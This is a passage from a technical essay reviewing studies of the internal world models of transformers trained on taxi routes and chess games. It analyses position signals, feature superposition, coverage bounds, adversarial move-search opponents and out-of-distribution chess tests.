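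A separate part of the activations encodes the compass direction from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18.1°. With that part removed, the model reached only 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%, but at least 99.5% of its moves were still legal. The model can therefore follow the streets without reliably reaching its destination. The models trained on shortest paths also encode the direction to the destination, with errors of 23° to 26°, but the reading of intersections reached 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one.

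A trained probe can usually read the taxi's position from the shortest-path model's activations, but the X-to-T edit produced the intended move in only 26.8% of scenes, compared with 82% to 87% in models trained on random walks. The shortest-path model's next move therefore depends only weakly on the taxi's position, which fits the earlier suggestion that this model mostly follows a plan made at the start.

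### How a wrong intersection becomes active

The random-walk model's failures are easiest to see in what Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test. It consists of 20,000 generated rides whose origins and destinations are as far apart as those of the routes used to reconstruct the map, so most destinations are much further away than in training. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of these rides, although the position reading was correct 99% of the time.

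The first problem is that the model has features for 4,516 intersections but only 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 features can be at right angles to one another. The model also uses far fewer dimensions than it could, since 244 account for 90% of the variation among the features. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°. This overlapping storage is called superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in small artificial networks. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reading of one feature then contains its own signal plus interference from every active feature that overlaps with it.

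Let s be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, and let c be the similarity between its feature and that of a wrong intersection (the cosine of the angle between them). The reading for the wrong intersection is then

c × s + r,

where r is the interference from everything else in the activations. The wrong intersection becomes the most active when this exceeds s, which requires

r > (1 − c) × s.

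A weaker signal lowers this threshold for every wrong intersection, but it matters most for those with dissimilar features. The table applies the formula to the medians that Beckmann and colleagues report for three kinds of error. The last column uses a signal of 509, the level they restore it to in their repairs.

| | Signal (s) | Similarity (c) | Legal moves shared | Interference needed | Needed if s were 509 |
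|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless slip | 360 | 0.65 | 100% | 126 | 178 |
| Fatal slip | 244 | 0.38 | 33% | 151 | 316 |
| Full corruption | 171 | 0.08 | 0% | 157 | 468 |

During harmless slips, the interference on a typical intersection feature is about 56. With thousands of wrong features, a few will receive two or three times that much by chance, which can exceed a threshold of about 150 but not one of 468.

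When a wrong intersection's feature is active, the moves that are legal there affect the model's output. Beckmann and colleagues reproduced this effect by adding such a feature to 400 healthy states late in rides. At the strongest setting, the model's top choice became illegal in 48% of cases, and all of these moves were legal at the added intersection. Adding random directions of the same strength caused illegal moves in 12% of cases.

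Fatal slips account for 25% of the illegal moves in the stress test and full corruption for 29%. In another 24%, the right intersection is still the most active, but weaker activity from wrong ones makes an illegal move the most likely or nearly so. Another 16% come late in rides when the destination is still far away. In these cases, a signal that promotes stopping becomes active, and the activations are unusually large and noisy. Most of the remaining 6% or so occur because the model samples its moves and sometimes picks one to which it gave almost no probability.

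### Why most slips do no harm

The model's features tend to overlap more when their intersections have the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups with identical sets of legal moves, and 91% of features were more similar to their own group's average than to any other group's. For 61% of intersections, the nearest feature belongs to an intersection with the same legal moves. A randomly chosen intersection would match less than 10% of the time, because the most common set of moves applies to only 9.6% of intersections.

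Suppose the taxi is at a corner where it can go north or east, and the model confuses that corner with another that has the same two exits. Either move is legal at both corners. The researchers call this arrangement affordance packing, where an affordance is a legal move. It works because a mild loss of signal activates only similar features, and similar features usually represent corners with the same exits.

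The packing protects only the next move. After that, the model has to recover the right position to stay on the map, and it uses its record of earlier positions to do so. Beckmann and colleagues took 400 slips that the model corrected one move later and erased all but the last three positions. The model then found the right intersection in only 43.5% of cases, compared with 74% in matched rides without a slip.

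*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports similar grouping in a much simpler setting, with GPT-2 trained on random walks around 4 × 4 grids. The model's middle layers arranged the grid's points by their coordinates, but its last two layers grouped them by the available moves, with all the central points in one cluster.

The taxi model shows that a model can group positions with the same legal moves while the full position can still be read from it accurately. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models also tend to group boards with the same legal moves, and took this as a sign that the models hadn't learned to rely on the full board. The order of training helps explain how the grouping and an accurate position reading can coexist. After 3,000 updates, a smaller random-walk model already had the complete set of legal moves for 98% of intersections,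 but the position reading reached 90% accuracy for only 22% of them. The grouping comes first, probably because it is enough to predict most next moves, and the model separates the members of each group later.

How much the packing helps is less certain. Beckmann and colleagues show that confusing similar features is mostly harmless, but they don't compare their model with an otherwise identical one that lacks the grouping.

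### Late in a ride and far from the destination

In ordinary rides, the position signal gets stronger as the ride goes on and weaker as the distance to the destination increases. It drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such states make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the stress test, so their density ratio is about 54. (Because 0.1% is a rounded figure, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 36 to 109.)

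These states make up 5.4% of states in the stress test but account for 57.4% of the illegal moves, which is 10.6 times their share of states. The other 94.6% of states account for 42.6% of the illegal moves, or 0.45 times their share. A late, distant state is therefore about 24 times as likely to produce an illegal move as any other state in the test.

A higher error rate in late, distant states would hardly show up in training. Suppose these states make up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the stress test, and that in both the model's error rate is 24e in these states and e in the rest. The average error rate is then 0.999e + 0.001 × 24e = 1.02e in training and 0.946e + 0.054 × 24e = 2.24e in the stress test. Reducing the error rate in the rare states to e would cut the training error by about 2% and the stress-test error by more than half. The density-ratio bound would allow the stress-test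 error to be 54 times the training error, but in this example it is 2.2 times as high.

The effect on log loss is even smaller. If the model gave illegal moves a total probability of 10% in each of these states, its loss there would increase by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which averages to 0.0001 over all training states. By comparison, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 whenever a random walk chooses evenly between two turns.

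Late, distant states are rare only relative to the size of the training set. The training rides contain about 4.4 billion moves, so 0.1% of them is more than 4 million, or roughly 1,000 for each intersection. The model had plenty of examples of these states, but fitting them better would have reduced the total loss very little because other states contributed nearly all of it.

The remaining 42.6% of failures occur in states that, as a group, are slightly less common in the stress test than in training, so a coverage calculation with only these two groups predicts no increase in errors there. Dividing the states more finely would explain some of these failures. States with at least 40 moves made and 20 to go make up 0.4% of ordinary states and 15.0% of stress-test states. Even without the later group, the remaining states, with 40 to 59 moves made, are roughly 30 times as common in the stress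 test.

Beckmann and colleagues also found that the signal is weaker when a route contains moves the model considered unlikely, and when many other features resemble the one for the current intersection. The effect of unlikely moves fits the coverage explanation, but the effect of similar features doesn't, at least not directly, because we can tell which features are similar only by examining the trained model.

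Adversarial detours lead to the same part of the state space. A single forced move doesn't weaken the position signal any more than one of the model's own moves. But forced moves usually point away from the destination, so after many of them the taxi has followed an unlikely route for a long time and still has far to go. States with at least 40 moves made and 20 to go account for 32.3% of states in the detour test, about 80 times their share in ordinary rides.

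This also changes how to interpret the model's poor compression score. Beckmann and colleagues took pairs of 12-move routes to the same intersection and changed only the destination. The share of pairs that passed fell from 98.3% when the destination was one to four moves away to 16.7% when it was more than 60 moves away. In 99.8% of all cases, the reading at the end of both routes gave the correct intersection. The model had represented both routes as leading to the same place, and failed later, during the long continuations that the test requires.

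### Strengthening the signal without new data

If the map is good and the position signal is weak, strengthening the signal should prevent many failures. Beckmann and colleagues added the feature for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move, without changing the model's weights. The share of stress-test rides with no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two-thirds of the failures. The compression score rose from 52% to 69%. The completion rate for adversarial detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so most of those failures remained.

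The researchers got the true position by following the taxi on the real map, so the model couldn't make this repair by itself. The result was also partly guaranteed, because an intersection's feature raises the probability of its legal moves whatever caused the error. A second repair is better evidence for the diagnosis. The researchers kept the true signal and removed all other activity from the dimensions that encode position. This cut the probability of illegal moves by 80% in fatal slips and by 90% in cases where the right intersection was still the most active. Random edits of the same size had a much smaller effect.

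More training on late, distant states might help almost as much as the first repair, which supplies the true position from outside, but it wouldn't eliminate the failures. If it brought the failure rate in those states down to that of other states, total failures would fall to about 45% of their current level (42.6/0.946). The share of rides with an illegal move would then be about 3.8%, compared with 2.7% after the repair. This estimate ignores rides that would avoid one illegal move only to make another later.

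### Smaller models and predicting the next internal state

Teoh and colleagues trained two models with about 88 million parameters on the same random walks, and both do better in the stress test than the large model with 1.5 billion. One uses ordinary next-token training, while the other also learns to predict its own next internal state.

The second method, next-latent prediction (NextLat), trains a small network alongside the transformer. The small network takes the transformer's final activations after one move, and the next move, and predicts the final activations that follow. Training adjusts both networks, so the transformer's activations become easier to update one move at a time. The small network isn't needed after training.

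Ordinary next-token training doesn't require a transformer's current state to contain everything relevant from its history, because attention lets the model look up any earlier move. Teoh and colleagues prove that the state must contain all of the history relevant to the future if the model perfectly predicts both the next token and its own next internal state. In their proof, the state gives the next token, the state and token together give the next state, and so on to the end of the sequence. But the theorem doesn't imply that two routes to the same intersection must produce the same state, since a state that preserved the whole route would also satisfy it. Any merging of routes therefore has to come from the limited size of the state or from the way training happens to proceed.

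The table gives results from Beckmann and colleagues, who tested all three models the same way. A slip is any step where a wrong intersection is the most active.

| | Large model | Small model | Small model with NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, counting repeats | 4.7 billion | 28.4 billion | 28.4 billion |
| Stress-test rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Adversarial detours completed | 63.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
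| Steps with a slip | 1.52% | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Slips corrected within five moves | 67.8% | 91.2% | 77.4% |
| Average angle to the nearest feature | 48.1° | 47.1° | 42.2° |

The small models went through the data six times and the large model only once, which could explain the difference between them. Beckmann and colleagues tested another small model repeatedly during training, which helps to check this. Judging by its batch size, that model had processed about 2.9 billion tokens when 87.0% of its stress-test rides were free of illegal moves, and 19.7 billion when 95.0% were. After 4.7 billion tokens, the amount the large model processed, it would probably have scored around 89%, slightly below the large model's 91.5%. Smaller size therefore doesn't seem to be an advantage in itself.

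The two small models had the same training data and the same number of passes through it, so comparing them is cleaner. NextLat made slips less than half as common, but it reduced the share of rides with an illegal move only from 3.3% to 2.7%. Distinguishing a difference that small from chance would take more than 6,000 rides per model. The benefit was probably so limited because the NextLat model also corrected a smaller share of its slips. Multiplying each model's slip rate by the share of slips it failed to correct gives about 0.05% of steps for both.

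NextLat reduced detour failures much more in Teoh and colleagues' own tests, but those tests used random detours rather than adversarial ones, and destinations were at most 50 moves away. The advantage may therefore depend on the taxi avoiding the states where all these models perform poorly.

NextLat's features are also more crowded than the other small model's, with an average angle to the nearest neighbour of 42.2° instead of 47.1°, yet it confuses intersections less often. So crowding alone doesn't determine how often a model makes this error. Signal strength and noise must matter too, and training can strengthen the signal and reduce the noise even as the features overlap more.

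### Learning to use the map

A defender of coverage theory could accept all of this and reply that a model learns from data both its map and how to use it. On this view, the position signal is weak in late, distant states because training contained few of them. In the bound's terms, the repeated passes that helped the small models lowered the training error but left the density ratios unchanged.

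Interference in particular is likely to depend on the training distribution. Prieto and colleagues show that a network can arrange overlapping features so that they interfere usefully. In a model of word occurrences, for example, "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas" because the two often appear together. But the arrangement reflects the correlations in the training data, so when test inputs have different correlations, the interference matches the signal less well. Something similar could happen in the taxi model when a long history and a distant destination occur together.

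Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more late, distant states. If the extra examples removed the drop in the position signal, poor coverage would explain why the signal weakens in those states. Poor coverage still wouldn't explain why the result is usually a harmless slip, or which illegal move follows when it isn't. Those depend on which intersections have similar features, and the density ratio is the same however the model arranges them.

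### The random-walk model on the four tests

The direction test supports coverage theory even more strongly when we look inside the models. The noisy shortest-path model is as large as the random-walk model and was trained on more tokens, but its position reading is far less accurate. Broader data can also reduce failures without changing the model's method. Baumgartner and colleagues trained a model to find shortest paths on a grid after seeing a walk that visited every point once, and it failed completely with walks of other lengths. Further training on random walks raised its accuracy above 97% for walks of 10 to 50 steps. However, it still depended on the list of past directions in every layer, unlike their model trained only on random walks.

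The location test gives the coverage explanation its best support so far, because the failure rate is about 24 times as high in a group of states that is rare in training. Difficulty could account for part of this, since noise increases with the length of a ride. But the position signal normally gets stronger as a ride continues, so length alone can't explain the sudden drop. Rarity isn't the only cause either, since 42.6% of failures occur outside this group and crowded features also have an effect.

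On the equal-data test, the training objective clearly affected slips but had only a small effect on illegal moves. Zhong and colleagues found a similarly modest effect with the shortest-path data. When 1% of moves were replaced, their best objective for handling detours raised the share of successful rides from 69.2% to 73.3%. It also raised the compression score from 10.8% to 14.3%. Training on random walks instead raises the share of successful rides to 99%. For taxi routes, the choice of data matters far more than which of these objectives is used.

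The off-support test is less informative here, because a random walk could produce almost any of the stress-test routes. But we now know some of the features the model uses, which the earlier cases left open. The model encodes the taxi's position separately from the direction to the destination, so it can handle a new pair of origin and destination by combining parts it has learned from other rides. It can't combine everything this way, because the position signal fails when the taxi is still far from its destination late in a ride. The signal holds up late in a ride near the destination and early in a ride far from it, and training contains many examples of both.

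## Chess from move lists: an adversary searches for illegal moves

The adversarial detours in the taxi experiments force the model onto the street to which it assigns the lowest probability, whether or not this leads to an error. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, built a chess opponent that searches for errors directly. Before each move, it checks how the model would reply to every legal option, then plays the one most likely to provoke an illegal reply. It succeeded in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games, although 99.86% of that model's moves are legal in ordinary games. It succeeded much less often against a model trained on human games, whereas in Othello the model trained on random games was far more robust.

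### Models, opponents and soundness

The move lists give only a start square and an end square, such as e2e4, so a model has to work out which piece is moving. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 200,000 games in this notation. Given the start square of the next move in a real game, the model ranked a legal end square first 97.7% of the time. It was less accurate at finding all the legal end squares. When they took as many of its top predictions as the piece had legal end squares, 86% were legal.

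Balogh and Jelasity test whether a model is sound, meaning that the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence that leaves the game unfinished. Soundness is easier to achieve than exact knowledge of the rules, because a sound model may still give no probability to some legal moves. It is also a more realistic goal, since Gold proved in 1967 that exact rules can't be learned from examples alone, even for simple formal languages. A single illegal choice disproves soundness, and the definition avoids the 1% threshold that complicates the compression and distinction tests.

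They trained 24 GPT-2-style transformers, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Each model has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games between chess engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. One objective is ordinary next-token prediction, and another trains the model on all the legal moves at once. The other two are these same objectives with a board probe trained together with the model.

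The opponent plays White and the model plays Black, always choosing its top-ranked move. Each of the 1,000 games starts with 10 moves from a training game. (A move here is one player's turn.) The opponent wins if the model plays an illegal move or ends the game when it isn't over. Let m(b | h, a) be the probability that the model gives to reply b after history h and White's move a. The illegal-move search plays the legal move a with the highest value of

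max m(b | h, a), taken over all illegal replies b.

Balogh and Jelasity compare this search with four other ways of choosing White's moves. The table shows the percentage of games each opponent won against two models with ordinary next-token training. In the last three columns, random legal moves replace the familiar opening.

| How White chooses | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, 20 random opening moves | Human games, 40 random | Human games, 60 random |
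|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own favourite legal move | 17 | 29 | 20 | 24 | 35 |
| At random | 67 | 11 | 24 | 36 | 50 |
| Model's least likely legal move | 52 | about 7 | 17 | 27 | 37 |
| Move that most misleads a board probe | 54 | about 6 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| Illegal-move search | 97 | about 39 | 67 | 79 | 86 |

None of the 24 models is sound. This is hard to see from the usual measure, how often a model chooses legal moves on games it hasn't seen, which is 99.75% to 99.98% for the models trained on the three largest datasets. An opponent that plays the model's least likely move, as in the adversarial detours, is no better at causing illegal moves than one that plays at random, and either would make the human-game model look nearly sound.

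### Longer games give more chances to fail

The gap between 67% and 11% against a random opponent exaggerates the difference between the two models, because the random-game model played longer games. After the opening, its games lasted 107 moves on average, compared with 50 for the human-game model, which probably checkmates a random player quickly. The models played Black, so they made half of these moves. The random-game model therefore failed on about 1.3% of its turns and the human-game model on about 0.4%, a threefold difference rather than a sixfold one.

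The kind of failure matters even more. Balogh and Jelasity attribute 9.3 percentage points of the random-game model's 67% failure rate to illegal moves and 16.4 to false endings. For the human-game model, illegal moves account for 4.9 points of the 11% and false endings for 2.4. The illegal-move rate per turn is therefore about 0.17% for the random-game model and 0.19% for the human-game model, close to their rates of 0.14% and 0.15% in ordinary games. Many of the failures missing from this breakdown probably came late in long games, but some could also be illegal moves.

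About 70% of the Lichess games stop early, usually because someone resigns, so a model trained to imitate them should sometimes predict the end of an unfinished game. This seems to explain most of the human-game model's 29% loss rate against its own top-ranked moves, since these false endings account for 21 of the 29 percentage points. Every random game in the training data ended according to the rules, so early stopping can't explain any false endings from the random-game model.

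### Broad data and few examples per position

A random opponent plays the kind of moves the random-game model was trained on, so that model's density ratios should be low. The same opponent soon leads the human-game model into positions that people almost never reach. If errors depended only on the density ratio, the human-game model should fail more often than the random-game model. It doesn't, and dataset size can't explain why, because the two datasets contain similar numbers of moves (0.97 billion random and 1.14 billion human).

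But a low density ratio doesn't guarantee many examples of anything in particular. There are 119,060,324 legal ways to play the first six moves of a chess game, so 10 million random games can include at most about 8% of them. Human games omit most of these sequences and repeat the popular ones thousands of times. Broad data lowers the density ratio for unusual positions, but the learner may then need many more examples to reach the same training error.

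The two models' similar error rates on ordinary games suggest that this disadvantage was small on average. But an opponent that searches for errors exploits them more easily in the random-game model, for at least two likely reasons.

The first is that a random-game model has to spread its probability over many moves. Perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict as the data, is 5.8 per token for the random-game model and 2.2 for the human-game model. A move usually takes two tokens, so these figures correspond to roughly 33 and 5 equally likely moves. An illegal move with a probability of 5% could easily outrank every legal one in the random-game model, but rarely in the human-game model.

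The second reason, proposed by Balogh and Jelasity, is that the human-game model steers play back towards familiar positions. It has learned to make good moves as well as legal ones, and good moves limit what its opponent can do next. The random openings support this explanation. After 60 random moves, the illegal-move search wins 86% of games against the human-game model, more than twice its usual share. Sampling the model's moves from its four most likely tokens, instead of always taking the top one, also raises the search's success rate from about 39% to 65%.

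Even so, the human-game model never does worse against the search than the random-game model, which loses 97% of games. But when Balogh and Jelasity compared the moves each model allows with the full set of legal moves, the models trained on random games matched that set more closely, so the results against the search don't show that random data give worse representations. Random games are better evidence of everything the rules permit, even though strong play makes it easier to keep choosing a legal move.

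### An average-error bound against a searching opponent

The simple bound assumes a fixed test distribution, but the illegal-move search chooses its inputs by examining the model, so it can concentrate on the rare inputs where the model makes errors.

As a rough calculation, suppose White has 30 legal moves each turn and the random-game model has an independent 0.14% chance of replying illegally to each. A random opponent, who tries one move per turn, would wait about 714 turns for an illegal reply. The search considers all 30, so it should find one in about 24 turns, or 48 moves counting both sides. The actual games lasted 51.5 moves on average. The close match is partly luck, because half of the search's wins were false endings, but the calculation shows that an error rate this low offers little protection against such a search.

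The density-ratio bound becomes useless even sooner. If the training games are random and a position has 30 legal moves, an opponent that deliberately picks one of them makes the resulting history 30 times as probable as in training. The bound then allows an error rate of 30 × 0.14%, or 4.2%. After two such choices the ratio is 900 and the bound exceeds 100%, even if we ignore the model's own replies. Random training data can cover a random opponent well, but no dataset can give a low ratio for every sequence of moves an opponent might choose.

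A worst-case guarantee may still be possible, because a model that had learned one correct procedure for updating the board and another for finding legal moves would have no errors to find. But we can't tell from an average error of 0.14% how close a model is to that. The human-game model has almost the same ordinary error rate, yet the search beats it less than half as often. The difference comes from which positions cause errors and whether the opponent can reach them.

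### Past move 150

Balogh and Jelasity removed all games longer than 150 moves from the training data. Many of their models suddenly become very unreliable beyond that length, especially those trained on large datasets with the all-legal-moves objective. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models don't use an abstract board that is independent of game length.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training can't teach it useful vectors for places that no game reaches. A correct procedure for tracking the board could therefore fail when it receives these untrained vectors. In support of this, Balogh and Jelasity found that LLaMA-style models, which encode place by rotating vectors instead, could play legal moves past 150. But these models also became less reliable around that point, so GPT-2's design isn't the whole explanation.

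The cutoff may also have encouraged a shortcut. Every training game that reaches move 150 ends there, so a model can predict that ending by counting moves without checking the board. Models that learn separate rules for each length, as some trained on running sums do, would also fail here.

*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) separates the effect of unfamiliar game lengths from that of unfamiliar positions. Walker and Lyons trained models on 10 million human games to output the exact board after every move, then tested them on random games, both at full length and cut to the lengths of human games. Differences between architectures remained on the shortened games, so length alone can't account for them. Testing at full length revealed further failures and sometimes changed which architecture did best.

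### Training on every legal move

The all-legal-moves objective replaces the single next token with a set of targets. The model first learns to give equal probability to every square with a movable piece, then to every legal destination for the chosen piece. The training histories and their density ratios stay the same. But the targets now distinguish unplayed moves that are illegal from those that are merely bad, which the tournament games in Othello did not.

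With this objective, the share of illegal moves on ordinary human games fell from 0.15% to 0.02%. The model's replies also matched the full set of legal moves more closely. Yet a random opponent won 91% of games against this model, up from 11%.

Game length again explains much of this. The model learned to treat all legal moves alike rather than favor winning ones, so its games lasted 132 moves after the opening instead of 50. With the 10-move opening, the average comes close to the point where these models break down. Illegal moves account for only 15 of the 91 points and false endings for 2, so most of the other failures probably came after move 150. The training objective also helped the random-game model last longer against the illegal-move search, 81 moves instead of 52, although the search still succeeded 99% of the time. Better training signals seem to make the model follow the rules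 more reliably in games of familiar length, but not in longer ones.

### Do the models use the board?

Balogh and Jelasity could read most of the board from their models' final layer, but they doubt that the models use this information to choose moves. One reason is that the opponent that tries to mislead the board probe makes the probe less accurate but wins only 54% of games against the random-game model, fewer than a random opponent does.

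Only 19% of the illegal moves this opponent provoked from the human-game model, and 14% of those from the random-game model, would have been legal on the board the probe found. Since that board was usually good enough to rule out the move the model chose, the error probably came from how the model used the board, or from a part of the network that doesn't use it.

Finally, they compared the change in the final activations that would improve the next-token prediction with the change that would improve the board reading. The two directions were almost at right angles, but two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions usually are too.

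In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) reached the opposite conclusion by editing the models' internal representation of the board. He trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on the same collection of Lichess games. In 5,000 positions, he found the piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 41% to 92% in the larger model and from 41% to 90% in the smaller one.

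Some later computation evidently uses the fact that the edited square is empty, so this edit did more than discourage moves from that square. With the edit, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on the edited board, but only 85.4% were legal on the original one. At least 6.6% must therefore have been legal only on the edited board, such as a move by another piece onto the empty square. Without the edit, 99.9% of moves were legal on the original board.

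The two studies' results differ mostly because they test different layers. Karvonen edited one layer at a time in the smaller model. The share of legal moves was 85.5% when he edited the fifth layer, 56.8% for the seventh and 42.5% for the eighth and last, which is barely above the 41.0% without an edit. By the final layer, the model's move is largely determined, so editing the board representation there has little effect. Balogh and Jelasity probed only that layer. Their results show that the board representation has little influence there, but not that it had little influence in earlier layers.

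The probes also use different labels. Karvonen labels pieces as mine or yours, following Nanda and colleagues, who added their edits at every layer of Othello-GPT. Balogh and Jelasity label them black or white, which is harder for a linear probe to read. Researchers could test whether the board reading has a causal role in the failures that Balogh and Jelasity found. They would take positions where the illegal-move search succeeds, read the board from the middle layers, correct any errors and check whether the moves become legal.

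### Random openings and imitation of weak players

Karvonen also tested how well his models play after unusual openings, against the chess engine Stockfish on its weakest setting. The table gives the models' win rates in percent, with draws counting as half a win. The skill edit adds to the model's activations the difference between their averages in games by strong and weak players.

| | Normal start | Normal start, skill edit | 20 random moves | 20 random moves, skill edit |
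|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-layer model | 69.6 | 72.3 | 16.7 | 43.2 |
| 8-layer model | 49.6 | 54.8 | 15.7 | 31.3 |

A game that begins with 20 random moves probably has weak players, so a model trained to predict human moves should predict weak moves in it. This could explain part of the drop in win rate from 69.6% to 16.7%, which otherwise looks like a typical failure of coverage. A probe for player skill classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Adding the skill edit recovered about half of the lost win rate in both models, so they still had much of the ability they seemed to have lost.

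Random openings might also have made games more even for any pair of players. In the discussion below his post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen reports a control that rules this out as the main cause. A stronger setting of Stockfish beat the weakest one 81.2% of the time, with or without 20 random opening moves. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, he writes that the remaining half of the loss could come from poor generalization or from the crudeness of the edit.

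This test goes beyond covariate shift, because the right answer changes too. Training rewards the model for predicting the moves players would make, but the win rate measures how well it plays, so a model that predicts perfectly could still lose. This could also have affected Balogh and Jelasity's results after random openings, because a model that imitates weak players would take longer to win and so have more chances to make an illegal move.

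### Chess on the four tests

The direction test gives a mixed result. Broader data made the large models less robust as measured by the share of games lost, but made almost no difference to their rate of illegal moves per turn against a random opponent. Among models trained on 500,000 games, the random-game model did slightly better on the second measure, making illegal moves on about 1.5% of its turns, compared with 2.2% for the Millionbase model. The amount of data had a much larger effect. Increasing the number of random games from 500,000 to 10 million cut the share of games lost through illegal moves from 61% to 9% without changing the training distribution.

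On the location test, the human-game model fails more often as random openings take it further from familiar play, as the coverage explanation predicts. The random-game model's mistakes are harder to explain this way. When it makes an illegal move with one of its own pieces, that piece is usually the king. Kings move often in random games, but whether a king's move is legal depends on every enemy piece that could attack its new square. These mistakes are therefore probably due more to the difficulty of the rule than to a shortage of examples.

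The equal-data test shows that what a model learns matters as well. Balogh and Jelasity say that training a board probe together with the model has a negligible effect. This is true for most of their comparisons, but for the human-game model it reduced a random opponent's success after 60 random moves from 50% to 34%. The two models had the same training games and almost identical ordinary error rates (0.15% and 0.17%). A gap this large is very unlikely to come from chance in the sample of 1,000 games, though it could come from variation between training runs. Walker and Lyons also found that architectures had nearly the same accuracy on human games once models reached about 18 million parameters, but still differed at 43 million on random games cut to the same lengths.

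On the off-support test, every game longer than 150 moves has an infinite density ratio. The GPT-2 models collapse on these games, but some of the LLaMA models continue to play legally. Since the training games were the same, the difference must come from the architecture and what each model learned. Unfamiliar positions do not always cause a collapse either. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), the models chose good moves in puzzles unlike their training data.

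## Chess positions absent from the training data

A chess model that receives only move lists may make an illegal move because it has tracked the board incorrectly or because it has misapplied the rules to the correct board. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár ruled out the first cause by giving a transformer the board itself. They trained it on hundreds of millions of positions, excluding certain kinds, and then tested it on the excluded kinds. Its moves were nearly always legal but often differed from a strong engine's choices.

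### Removing whole kinds of board

The positions come from ChessBench, a dataset that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) drew from 10 million online games and introduced in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Each position has one label, the move that Stockfish scored highest. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár started with about 528 million positions and removed some 2.5 million in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Either can happen only after a pawn has reached the far side of the board and become another piece.

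The model has about 270 million parameters. Its input is a line of text that gives the contents of every square and whose turn it is, but not the earlier moves. It outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal one.

The removed boards have zero training probability, so the bound allows an error rate of 100% on them. About 85% of ordinary test positions are also missing from the training set, but they could have appeared in it.

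The researchers also tested shuffled starting positions, including those of Chess960, a variant that rearranges the pieces behind the pawns. Finally, they made crowded boards with a king on each side, 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights. The table shows percentages of boards. Each set has 1,000 boards, except the Chess960 set, which has 959. The last column leaves out boards with fewer than ten legal moves.

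| | Legal move | Engine's best move | One of engine's ten best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Unseen puzzles | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Extra pieces of a type | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0 | 22.8 | 84.6 |
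| Crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

In a position with 30 legal moves, picking at random from the 1,968 outputs would give a legal move about 1.5% of the time.

### Where the illegal moves occur

On the unseen puzzles, the model made four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces. A pinned piece shields its own king from attack, so it can't leave the line of attack. There were 342 boards with a pinned piece, and the model made illegal moves on just over 1% of them. One of the four moves would have been checkmate if it had been legal. The model made no illegal moves on the ordinary puzzles, but the difference could be due to chance. If the true rates were equal, all four errors would fall in the unseen set one time in 16.

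The score on Chess960 starting positions is less impressive than it looks, because a model can play a legal pawn move without taking the shuffle into account. Any pawn can advance one or two squares at the start of a game, however the pieces behind it are arranged. According to the opening-move counts listed by Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, the model advanced a pawn on 851 boards, made a legal knight move on 74 and made an illegal move on the other 34. Excluding pawn advances, 31% of its moves were illegal.

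On the crowded boards, Black has only a king, so White can't be in check and none of White's pieces can be pinned. Each of the 98 illegal moves must therefore either put the two kings next to each other or break a simpler rule, for example by landing on a square that already holds a white piece.

The model also made illegal moves in full games of standard chess, though only 0.08% of the time. The researchers suggest that these errors may come from boards with promoted pieces, which made up 0.29% of the positions where it was the model's turn. But if the model erred on those boards at the 2.8% rate measured on boards with extra pieces, they would account for only about a tenth of the illegal moves. The remaining error rate of roughly 0.07% is low enough that the model would often make no illegal moves on a test set of 1,000 boards.

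### Why move quality is harder to compare

The model's knowledge of the rules seems to carry over to new boards much better than its strategy does. A later version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the model's rule-based reasoning as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

The puzzles give the fairest comparison, because both sets come from the same source and usually have only one good move. Agreement with the engine fell from 70.5% to 67.7% on the unseen puzzles, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of puzzles solved completely fell from 58.8% to 54.7%, although the unseen puzzles had slightly shorter solutions. The model's strategy was therefore nearly as good on unseen positions when the task stayed the same.

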